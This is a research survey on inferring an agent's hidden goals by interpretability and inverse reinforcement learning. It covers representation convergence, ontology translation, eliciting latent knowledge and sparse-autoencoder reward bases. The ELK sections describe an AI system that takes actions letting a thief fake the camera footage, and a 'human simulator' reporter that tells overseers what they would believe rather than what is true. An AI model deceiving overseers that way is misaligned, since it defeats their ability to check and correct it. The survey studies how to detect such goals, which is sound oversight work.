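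Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes both learners make the same predictions about the observables. An investigator and an agent who know only the CoinRun training levels could make the same predictions about those levels. But the coin is always at the end of them, so a translation that matches the agent's "end" with the investigator's "coin" satisfies the theorem as well as the correct translation does. Once the investigator moves the coin, the two learners no longer share a distribution, and the theorem does not apply. A game-playing agent might not even have a predictive model to compare, since it was trained to choose actions.

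The theorem also puts no limit on how hard a translation is to compute. Encryption is an extreme case, because an encrypted message can contain all the information in the original and still be unreadable in practice without the key. The weighted sums in inverse reinforcement learning require a translation simple enough that a reward linear in the agent's concepts is also linear in the investigator's.

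Whether a natural latent exists can also depend on how we divide the world into observables. If two particles drift together, the position of either one is a good guide to the other's, so their approximate shared position is redundant. But a physicist might instead describe the pair by its midpoint and the distance between the particles, which can be completely independent, leaving nothing redundant. One reply is that physics gives us a preferred division, because things interact with their immediate surroundings and observers sense the world one place at a time. That seems reasonable for gases and gears, but midpoints and distances are ordinary physical quantities too, and this reply gives no reason to exclude them. The preferred division is also less clear for a paragraph of text.

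The theorem does not show that learners will converge, so the case for a shared vocabulary has to rest on observations of people and networks. Wentworth and Lorell mention that babies learn new words from a few examples, which suggests that babies have already worked out most of the candidate meanings before hearing the word. Both writers also cite evidence that different networks organize their inputs in similar ways.

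### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks trained on different kinds of data converge toward a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and improve. If an image network and a language model organize the world in the same way, it would be less surprising if people did too.

Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. An image network turned each picture into a point in its activation space, and a language model did the same for each caption. For each pair, they found the ten nearest pictures in the first space and the ten nearest captions in the second, then counted how many belonged to the same pairs. If three of the ten matched, the score was 0.3. Unrelated networks would score about 0.01 on average. They found that more capable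 language models scored higher when compared with image networks.

Two papers from 2026 reexamined this result. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some measures of similarity rise with the size of a network even when there is no real similarity. One reason is that wider networks have more activations per input. With 1,024 inputs and thousands of activations for each, even two sets of random numbers will appear somewhat related under measures that compare the overall shape of the spaces. Another reason is that deeper networks have more layers to compare. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and more comparisons give a better match by chance.

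To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, recomputed the score each time, and took a high percentile of the results as the threshold that counts as zero. If the threshold is 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or 0.17. They repeated the search for the best-matching layers with each shuffle so that the threshold included the effect of searching.

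Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of overall shape, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbor score. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which items were near each other, but not on how far apart they were. The researchers therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighborhoods.

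Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned how much even the shared neighborhoods mean. In a collection of 1,024 items, a picture's ten nearest neighbors make up about 1% of the collection, and some of them are there only because nothing closer is available. The image network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA shared 13.5% of their nearest neighbors in this collection, but only 0.8% when the researchers expanded it to 15 million items.

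Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more items to choose from does not make every pair of networks disagree. Vision and language models also kept their original level of agreement when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items, which is 150,000 neighbors in the largest collection. The two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but arrange the details differently. For a photograph of a car, the vision model's nearest neighbor may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make of car in any pose.

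Richer descriptions closed only part of the gap between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of different lengths for a standard set of labeled photographs and found that agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Measured with CKA, which mostly reflects broad structure, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% of the agreement between vision models. When the researchers compared the full ordering of distances between pictures, the figure was 51–58%. Within single categories it was 77–85%, so the models' finer distinctions differ but are still related.

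The trend with capability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models. When they measured capability by performance on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models did not continue the original upward trend. The trend partly continued on two older measures that are closer to predicting text. The researchers kept the vision models fixed, so better vision models might still raise the scores.

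### What similar neighborhoods mean for a reward

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) asks whether these findings conflict only because they use different standards of similarity, and proposes describing what two models share by which standards the pair meets. Inferring rewards requires a fairly strict standard, because a weighted sum of the investigator's features must be able to reproduce the agent's reward. Two networks can have the same nearest neighbors for every input without meeting it.

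Suppose one network places three situations on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and another places them at 0, 1 and 100. Each situation has the same nearest neighbor in both networks. An agent using the first network could have a reward equal to the position, which gives the situations rewards of 0, 1 and 3. No single weight on the second network's position can reproduce these rewards, because a weight of 1 matches the second situation but gives the third a reward of 100, and a weight of 0.03 matches the third but gives the second a reward of 0.03. A curved function would work, but the investigator would have to learn the curve from behavior, which takes more varied trials, as it does for other flexible rewards.

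Average scores can also hide disagreement about particular inputs. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) introduces a measure of how much vision models agree about a single image, and uses it to choose images that raise or lower the agreement between vision and language models. An investigator looking for a hidden goal will often care most about unusual situations, such as a coin in the wrong place, and a high average over ordinary photographs is weak evidence of agreement in those situations.

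Results from recordings of brain activity are similarly mixed. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) studied networks trained on electrical recordings from the scalp, using data from six people who watched a television series. Networks whose activations better captured known properties of the recordings were more similar to each other, but larger networks were not consistently more similar. The better networks also matched language models more closely in overall structure. They did not consistently match vision models, and local neighborhoods showed no consistent trend. Gröger and colleagues found almost the reverse for images and text, where it was the local agreement that held up. The study compares networks trained on brain recordings, so it provides only indirect evidence about human concepts.

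Networks that receive the same kind of data agree strongly with one another, which is the most favorable result for the investigator. If this agreement extended to game-playing agents, a feature list that worked for one agent might work for the next. But these networks learned from large and varied collections of images or text, whereas a CoinRun agent learns from a single game. The similarity scores also do not measure how a network uses its concepts. Koepke and colleagues cite 2025 work showing that networks can function similarly even when their internal representations differ, so similar behavior is not good evidence of shared concepts.

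### Matching individual concepts

A neighborhood score compares two whole spaces, but a reward basis is made of individual features, so it would be more useful to know whether a particular unit in one network has a counterpart in another. There is some evidence of this for vision. Koepke and colleagues describe "Rosetta Neurons", a 2023 study by Dravid and colleagues that found units responding to similar visual concepts in models with different architectures, tasks and training data. Koepke and colleagues also cite a 2015 finding by Lenc and Vedaldi that the early layers of different image networks are more interchangeable than the later ones. That is less encouraging for inferring goals if the concepts that guide an agent's choices form in the later layers.

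Researchers could make the same comparison with sparse autoencoders by training one on each network, running the same inputs through both networks, and pairing the features that activate on the same inputs. Suppose a feature in one game-playing agent and a feature in another both activate near the end of a level. If the comparison used only training levels, where the coin is always at the end, a "coin" feature in one agent could match an "end" feature in the other perfectly. If the match also held on levels where the coin was elsewhere, it would suggest that both agents had learned the concept of the end of a level, and the investigator would have a good reason to put it on the list.

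Failure to find a match would be harder to interpret, because even dictionaries trained on the same network can differ. If a match were found, two agents could still both track the coin's position while only one tried to reach the coin.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The hypothesis covers people as well as networks, so comparing networks with each other cannot fully test it. Chess offers a direct test because human players developed their concepts over centuries, while the program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games. Earlier work had found human-like chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human players did not have, then tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

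They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something concise that helps another player solve a task. They assumed that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activation space. To find a direction v, they solved an optimization problem:

minimize ‖v‖₁, subject to constraints that define the concept

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimizing it leaves most entries at zero, much as the sparsity penalty does in a sparse autoencoder. Some concepts apply to a single position, and others explain a sequence of moves. For concepts that explain sequences, Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search through possible continuations as well as its network, because both affect which move AlphaZero chooses.

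They then kept only the directions whose concepts were both novel and teachable. To be novel, a concept had to contain information that was present in the network's representation of AlphaZero's games but missing from its representation of human games. To be teachable, it had to help another AI system that had no prior knowledge of it. The researchers made chess puzzles from positions that illustrated the remaining concepts.

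In one of these positions, most players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where they are already attacking. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side, which Schut and colleagues describe as the only plan that keeps its advantage. The grandmasters first tried to solve such puzzles without help. After studying AlphaZero's moves in example positions, all four became better at finding the moves it would choose. Their comments also suggested they understood and appreciated its plans.

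The study compared the same four people before and after, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The grandmasters also learned each concept from examples, without a name or definition, so it is hard to tell whether each of them acquired the concept that the direction represents or a related one that leads to the same moves.

Even so, the study supports part of the case for convergence. AlphaZero shares some concepts with people, and expert players can apparently learn others quickly. This suggests that an investigator could extend a human vocabulary to cover more of what a network represents. The study does not show that people can learn most of the network's concepts, because the filter had already discarded those that another AI system could not learn. The method would also miss any concept that AlphaZero does not represent as a single direction.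 Centuries of human chess had not produced the new concepts, so a list of existing chess terms would have omitted them.

That omission might not matter for inferring AlphaZero's goal, though. Its training rewarded the result of the game, and any chess player would include "winning" on the list. Schut and colleagues distinguish this final objective from the temporary ones that guide a particular plan, such as capturing a piece or controlling more of the board. An investigator who saw only a few moves from the position with the queen might infer that AlphaZero values having its pieces on one side of the board, when it was regrouping them there in order to win.

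## The case that an agent's concepts have to be translated

An investigator who cannot assume that a network shares human concepts has to find out how the two sets of concepts are related. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that the two sets will not converge enough to make this work unnecessary. They accept that the gap may have narrowed while machines were approaching human performance, but they expect it to widen as machines learn to do things people cannot. That forecast is uncertain, since four grandmasters did learn from AlphaZero, but they also point to adversarial examples, which already exist. These are inputs with small, seemingly meaningless changes that drastically alter a network's output.

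Even if the concepts overlapped completely, the investigator would still need to know which activations stand for "coin" and which for "end of the level".

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) studies an agent that replaces its own model of the world. An ontological crisis occurs when the agent's goal has no clear definition in the new model. For example, an agent that models the world with classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms, its goal no longer determines which states it should prefer.

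Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the world, and the inputs are only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U be a utility function that gives a number to each state of the old ontology. Let φ be a stochastic map, which takes a state s of the new ontology and returns a probability for each old state o. The translated goal is the composite U∘φ:

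(U∘φ)(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U(o)

The sum runs over all the old states. To choose φ, de Blanc also defines a map in the other direction, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse. He then searches for the pair of maps that lets each model best simulate the other. For each action, a program translates a state into the other model, applies the action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the original model's prediction. It also compares the two models' predictions of what the agent will see. The discrepancies in both comparisons are measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

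In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the search and the translated utilities. For comparison, the last column shows a different goal, standing in the third of the four old places.

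| New place | Old place, according to φ | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of reaching the right end translates cleanly into the agent's concepts, partly because the agent can see when it is there. The other goal translates into a strong preference for the fourth place and a weaker one for the middle.

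An investigator usually needs to translate in the opposite direction, from the agent's model to a human one. Suppose the agent's model has five places, the investigator's has four, and the agent wants to stand in the middle of its five. De Blanc's φ⁻¹ gives that goal a value of 0.27 in the investigator's second place, 0.28 in the third and 0 at the ends. The investigator would see a weak and nearly equal preference for two places, although the agent strongly prefers one. Even the best available translation loses the goal, because the investigator's model has no middle place.

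De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it is computationally intractable for large ontologies. The method also requires both models to be written as explicit tables of states, which an investigator does not have for a neural network or for human concepts.

### Finding diamonds in an unfamiliar model

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses how to program an agent with unlimited computing power to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond is made of carbon atoms each bound to four other carbon atoms, so the goal seems exact, but the programmers could fail for two reasons. They might not know the true physics of their universe, and so not know what carbon ultimately is. Or they might know exactly what diamond is but not how to find it inside the agent's model.

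Arbital illustrates the problem of unknown physics with hypothetical programmers who know only about classical atoms. Their agent can consider only universes made of such atoms, and its utility function counts the carbon atoms with the right bonds. When the agent observes quantum effects, none of its hypotheses describes the real universe directly. The simplest one that fits is a giant computer, made of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the imaginary universe outside that computer. The cause is the same as in Bayesian IRL with a missing feature, where the posterior concentrates on the nearest available hypothesis.

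A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says nobody has proposed a formula for it. Rebinding can also require the agent to settle questions that the original goal left open, such as whether carbon-14, which has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon.

CoinRun's code specifies what a coin and a wall are, so someone studying a CoinRun agent faces an unknown representation but no unknown physics. According to Arbital, the representation problem should also appear first in more ambitious systems, because an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics. If so, a translation that works for a network today might stop working after further training.

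### Goals that refer to the agent's own model

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth argues that human values raise the same difficulty. People value things like trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their own models of the world. A person may want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and want this to be true even if they never find out. Their values therefore depend on more than what they see or believe. But their values can't take the exact physical state of the world as an input, since people had values long before they knew about quantum fields.

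The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in another model of it, corresponds to these latent variables, and what "corresponds" means. Sometimes nothing does, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. Wentworth is more optimistic about concepts like "tree", because trees form a repeated pattern that would help any learner make predictions.

If an AI system that tries to serve human values uses a person's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but if it uses a better model, the things the person values may not be defined in it. The roles are reversed when an investigator studies a trained agent. The agent's goal is a function of variables in the network, and the investigator's model may not include those variables.

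Wentworth also explains that an agent's choices depend on its estimates of the latent variables, so they do not reveal how it would value a difference it cannot detect, or one that its choices never affect. Amin and Singh ignore such differences, which is reasonable for an agent whose abilities stay fixed. But if the agent later gains better sensors, differences that had no effect on its behavior could begin to matter.

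### The vault and the two reporters

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) recast the problem of translation as a training problem. In their example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault. A large network, the predictor, takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterward. The system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

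Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on situations simple enough for them to know the answer and hope it also answers correctly in harder ones.

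Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the variables in the predictor's model that determine where the diamond is and converts them into human terms. A human simulator uses only the actions and the video to predict what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
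|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video perfectly | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include the first two rows but not the third, because nobody could label the third correctly. The two reporters therefore have the same training loss. Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator. If people mislabeled 1% of the training cases, the simulator would reproduce their mistakes and match every label, while the translator would fail to match 1% of them.

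### From an agent's knowledge to its goal

Christiano and colleagues want to know what a network has inferred about the world, while an investigator of goals wants to know what an agent is pursuing. Both need to translate internal variables into human terms, and a wrong translation can fit every example that people can check.

The problem is in one respect worse for goals, because people have no way to check them comparable to checking, at least in easy cases, whether a diamond is on a pedestal. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose questions about the outside world and avoided claims about what an AI is "trying" to do. Suppose a reporter attached to the CoinRun agent learns to name what the agent is heading for, using labels from a person who watches it play. On the original levels, the person would write "coin" every time. Scored against those labels, a reporter that imitated the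 person would always be right, while one that correctly translated the agent's goal as "end of the level" would always be wrong.

The investigator could improve the labels by using only levels where the coin is somewhere other than the end of the level. But a person watching those levels still could not tell an agent that seeks the end from one that seeks a tall, left-facing wall, and the reporter would learn whichever label the person used.

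### Whether translation comes by default

These thought experiments may make translation look harder than it is. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate, because the predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, and reading off the answer could be easier than simulating a person's reasoning. A commenter on the Arbital page similarly objects that whatever process taught the agent a concept could presumably find it again in a new model, and that the diamond problem is difficult only because someone in the example defines "diamond" by hand. The natural latents theorem also guarantees that a translation exists for some concepts.

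Training may not find a translation even if one exists. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But a translator may have to grow with the predictor, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Counting the people in a room is fairly simple if the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, but it takes a more complex function if the predictor represents molecules, atoms or quantum fields. Past some point the human simulator becomes simpler than the translator. Penalizing computing time is more promising, because a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a clever set of training questions could make this advantage decisive.

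Another idea is to penalize reporters that wait for the predictor's final output, since the human simulator needs the finished video. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is compromised, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the thief decides. A reporter penalized for waiting would do best to report what people will believe, because that is determined before the thief decides.

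Better labels help only up to a point. People could operate the vault themselves, try to fool other people, and label the results from their own knowledge of the trick. A more capable system could still use a trick that depends on physics no human understands. People might then adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, that model would have no variable for "diamond", and people could label only the video.

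In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which published the vault problem, offered prizes for solutions. *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One winning idea was to penalize a reporter whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera in 1 second, then 0.5, then 0.25, until it goes up between two frames. The translator gives much the same answer each time, whereas the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". The penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, because inserting the word "not" changes the activations only slightly but greatly changes the world they describe. The organization described similar counterexamples to the other main families of proposals.

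These counterexamples all concern the worst case. The Alignment Research Center rejects a method if it fails for any plausible predictor, however unlikely, so the counterexamples do not show how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues also allow that large language models may mostly use human concepts. Translation could therefore happen by default in many existing networks. However, a low training loss is not evidence of translation, because a human simulator can achieve it as well as a reporter that translates.

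### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim treat translation as a problem of vocabulary. Researchers who find a unit that responds to positive and negative reviews and call it a "sentiment neuron" are likely to assume that it tracks what people mean by sentiment. A new word would remind them that the network's concept may be different. Useful words are also general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to be informative. A complete description of a network's circuits would not be both.

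To create such a word, the researchers add one entry to a language model's vocabulary. They put the word into requests, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer, and adjust only the numbers that represent the word until the word makes the preferred answers more likely.

Their experiments used Gemma 2B, a small language model. In one, they trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests to ensure that an answer was 400–600 or 600–1,000 words long. On the test questions, the model never produced an answer of the requested length when the request used "ensure", but it succeeded much more often with the new word.

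In another experiment, researchers trained a new word for diversity and had the model guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten tries 69% of the time. The unmodified model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of finding the number was only about 20% even after 100 tries. The new word made its guesses much more varied.

Length and diversity are human concepts that the researchers taught to the model. An investigator needs to learn the model's own concepts, so the researchers also trained a word on the answers that Gemma had rated highest and lowest. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. The difference is modest, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4.

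Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, followed up with a larger model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behavior and the training examples. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant. To test a description, they replaced the new word in the request with the description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Another model's summaries of these descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, while the first synonym Gemma offered closed only 25%.

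Some of the synonyms made little sense to people. For a word that meant single-sentence answers, the model suggested "lack". Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash. An investigator who read "lack" in the ordinary sense would have misunderstood it.

### Whether a new word escapes the ambiguity

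A new word lets an investigator refer to a concept without describing it in existing terms, but it does not show which concept that is. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim explain that the word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred answers more likely. If two properties always occur together in those answers, the word could stand for either, just as a reward inferred from the original CoinRun levels could be for reaching the coin or for reaching the end of the level.

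The description of the "wrong answer" word is a good example. The training answers were incorrect, but the description called for confused or unhelpful replies, often just a random word or string of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, which means it produced answers that scored as even more wrong than the training examples. The description did very well on the researchers' own test, even though giving nonsense is different from giving an incorrect answer.

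Combining words can separate concepts that look alike. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained three words together, one each for short answers, answers that contained more numbers, and "likely" answers, to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer.

| Words in the request | Answers that were short | Answers that were "likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 74% | 72% |
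| Likely | 63% | 67% |
| Numerical | 5% | 10% |
| Numerical and short | 40% | 55% |
| Numerical and likely | 4% | 24% |

Used alone, "short" and "likely" have almost the same effect, and "short" is even slightly better at producing likely answers. Their effects differ when each is combined with "numerical", because "short" then makes many more answers short and "likely" does not. Like moving the coin, the combined request separates two concepts that otherwise have similar effects, and it takes much less work than designing a new environment. However, the researchers already knew which concepts they had trained, while an investigator would have to guess which combinations to try. The method also requires a model that accepts words, so it can't be used on the CoinRun agent.

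### Which concepts a model can put into words

Asking a model to describe its concepts can work only for those it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, present evidence that these are a small part of what a language model represents. They call this part the J-space. If "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. But the J-space is not involved in most of what the model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. When the researchers prevented Claude from using it, the model still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

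This could help an investigator find a goal that a model deliberately plans around, since such planning probably depends on the J-space. But a tendency that shapes the model's answers without planning might lie outside the J-space. The model could then describe its concepts as accurately as it can and still leave out the one that matters, and the investigator would have to look for that concept in the activations.

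## The case for taking reward features from the network itself

The strongest reason to build candidate rewards from a trained agent's own representations is that any difference between observations that affects its choice of action must also affect its activations. The agent chooses each action by passing an observation through its layers. If two observations produce the same activations at some layer, and no connection bypasses that layer, the agent gives every action the same probability in both cases. An agent that treats the end of a CoinRun level differently from other tall walls must therefore have different activations for the two, whereas a person's list of features might not distinguish them.

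With this approach, an investigator also does not need words for the agent's concepts in advance, and has to interpret only the few features that turn out to matter. A sparse autoencoder supplies the features before anyone infers the reward weights, as did the feature traces that Bobu and colleagues collected from people. Getting the features first leaves fewer ways to explain the same behavior than learning features and weights together.

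### The procedure

Let h(s) be the agent's activations in state s. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a layer and record h(s) in a broad sample of states, including some unlike the training levels.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these activations. For each state, it gives a strength fᵢ(h(s)) for every feature i in its dictionary.
3. Define the candidate rewards as R(s) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(h(s)).
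4. Infer the weights w from the agent's behavior, using a prior that favors few non-zero weights.
5. Amplify or suppress the features with large weights inside the network, and check that behavior shifts as predicted.
6. Use the inferred reward to predict behavior in situations that played no part in the earlier steps.

The fourth step needs a strong prior because dictionaries are so large. The largest one from Leask and colleagues has about 158 trillion possible combinations of three features.

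A common choice is a Laplace prior, which in its simplest form makes a set of weights e times less probable for each unit of Σ|wᵢ|. In the corridor with the coin always at the right end, a coin weight of 10 and an end weight of −6 fit the behavior as well as weights of 4 and 0. But their absolute values add up to 16 instead of 4, so the prior makes them e¹², or about 163,000, times less probable.

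The prior cannot show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the right end, and it can favor one merely because that feature has stronger activations. If the "coin" feature activates at strength 2 and the "end" feature at strength 1, a coin weight of 2 gives the same reward as an end weight of 4, so the prior favors "coin" by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Rescaling the features removes this bias, but the investigator still has to move the coin to find out which one the agent pursues.

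No published study seems to carry out all six steps on one trained agent, though researchers have done several of them separately. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, select a few reward features from a large set of candidates, but the candidates are polynomials of the state variables. *Basis for Intentions* infers rewards from fewer than 100 demonstrations, using features the observer learned in its own earlier training. Those features could therefore differ from the demonstrator's concepts, just as a human's list could.

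Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They study both the behavior and the activations of one agent, gpt-oss-20b, as it navigates grids, but they deliberately assume no reward structure and so infer no weights. For the fifth step, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, partly redirected a maze-solving agent by changing a single activation.

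### Retargeting the search

An investigator who can find a goal inside a network might also be able to replace it. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and called it retargeting the search. Designers would find the network's internal concept for what they want and the process it uses to search for plans, then make that concept the target of the search.

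The proposal assumes that the agent's network has a suitable concept, which Wentworth expects if some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. It also assumes that the network has developed a general-purpose search that can accept different goals, much as a navigation app accepts any destination.

Wentworth cautions that designers would probably have to compose the target in the network's own terms, because the network may not have a ready-made concept for it, and that they might have to repeat the process throughout training. They would still need to choose the right target, and he does not consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

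Commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* doubted that trained networks contain such a search. A network can consider only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, so its success depends mostly on the shortcuts that determine which plans it considers, and these may be specific to one goal. The chess program Stockfish could in principle search for ways to have as many pawns as possible, but its rules for recognizing winning moves and its tables of solved endgames would no longer help.

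Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and work for any goal. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is a useful guide to any destination. He also pointed out that people take on new tasks all the time, although he conceded that they mostly act out of habit.

An investigator can infer a reward even if the agent has no retargetable search, because the reward weights only have to describe what the agent does. The intervention step depends more on whether the agent has such a search, which is disputed. If the agent's goal is built into thousands of specialized shortcuts, amplifying one feature may change some of them and leave the rest directed at the old goal.

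### A reward that explains every policy

A rich enough basis can explain any behavior without identifying a goal. To see why, consider an agent that maximizes its discounted reward plus the entropy of its choices, which measures how random they are. The optimal policy for this objective is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, where the Q-values also count future entropy. The value of a state is then

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

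where the sum runs over the available actions.

Now take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and define the reward as

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

If every state has a value of 0, future states add nothing to Q(s, a), so it equals the immediate reward, log π(a | s). The Boltzmann rule then gives exactly π(a | s), and the value of each state is log Σ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0, as assumed. The policy is therefore optimal for this reward.

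In the corridor, the agent goes right 98.2% of the time. If the reward for each action is the natural log of its probability, going right gets −0.018 and going left gets −4.018. This reward fits the behavior perfectly, but it describes the agent only as preferring to do what it does. The same method works for an agent that wants coins and for one that acts at random.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, derived the full set of rewards that fit a given policy. With the entropy term weighted at 1, they are

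r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and v can be any function of the state. Okcu and colleagues' grid has 142 states and four actions, so a reward consists of 568 numbers. The policy fixes three numbers per state, or 426, and leaves 142 free. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one reward from this set by least squares, which gives a unique answer but does not show that the agent is pursuing it.

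This is a serious problem for a basis taken from the network, because the last layers compute the action preferences. A dictionary trained on those layers could reproduce log π with little more than one feature per action. A prior that favors few weights might then give this empty explanation a higher probability than a real goal that needs more features.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) also looks for the simplest reward that fits the policy, such as the one that needs the fewest features. In several gridworlds, they report rewards that are more interpretable and transferable than those from existing methods. But they derive the features from the policy and a model of the environment, so what counts as simple may differ when the features come from a network's last layer.

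The procedure has some protection against fitting a reward to any policy, because R(s) depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that a reward of this kind can explain a policy only if a system of equations has a solution. The grid gives 426 equations in 142 unknowns, so most policies have no such reward. Language models lack this protection if the state is the text so far. Each text determines the previous text and the last token, so its reward can encode how probable that token was.

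An investigator can also take features from an earlier layer, or from an earlier point in the agent's reasoning. Arghal and colleagues trained small networks called probes to extract information from a model's activations. Their best overall probe for plans predicted the model's next action 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing. A separate probe for the contents of the grid was 75% accurate before reasoning and 60% afterwards. The probes therefore recovered more about the situation and less about the next action from the earlier activations, but those activations still contained some action preferences.

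Testing the reward in another environment also helps. Cao and colleagues prove that optimal behavior in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, identifies a shared reward up to a constant. Suppose we reverse the corridor's controls so that pressing "right" moves the agent left. An agent trying to reach the right end will press "left" if it knows about the change. The log-policy reward from the original corridor predicts that it will keep pressing "right".

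This test has two limits. A network with fixed weights may never learn that the controls are reversed, and its behavior is then no longer optimal for the goal it had. The reward also has to stay the same function of the state and action. If the basis includes the network's current action preferences, they change with the behavior, and the log-policy reward fits in every environment. Transfer is therefore a useful test only after the investigator removes those preferences from the basis.

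The proof also requires an agent whose choices are suitably random. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an agent that always takes the best action shows which action it prefers but not how strongly. This limitation matters less when the investigator can read action probabilities from the network.

### Beliefs, plans and predicted values

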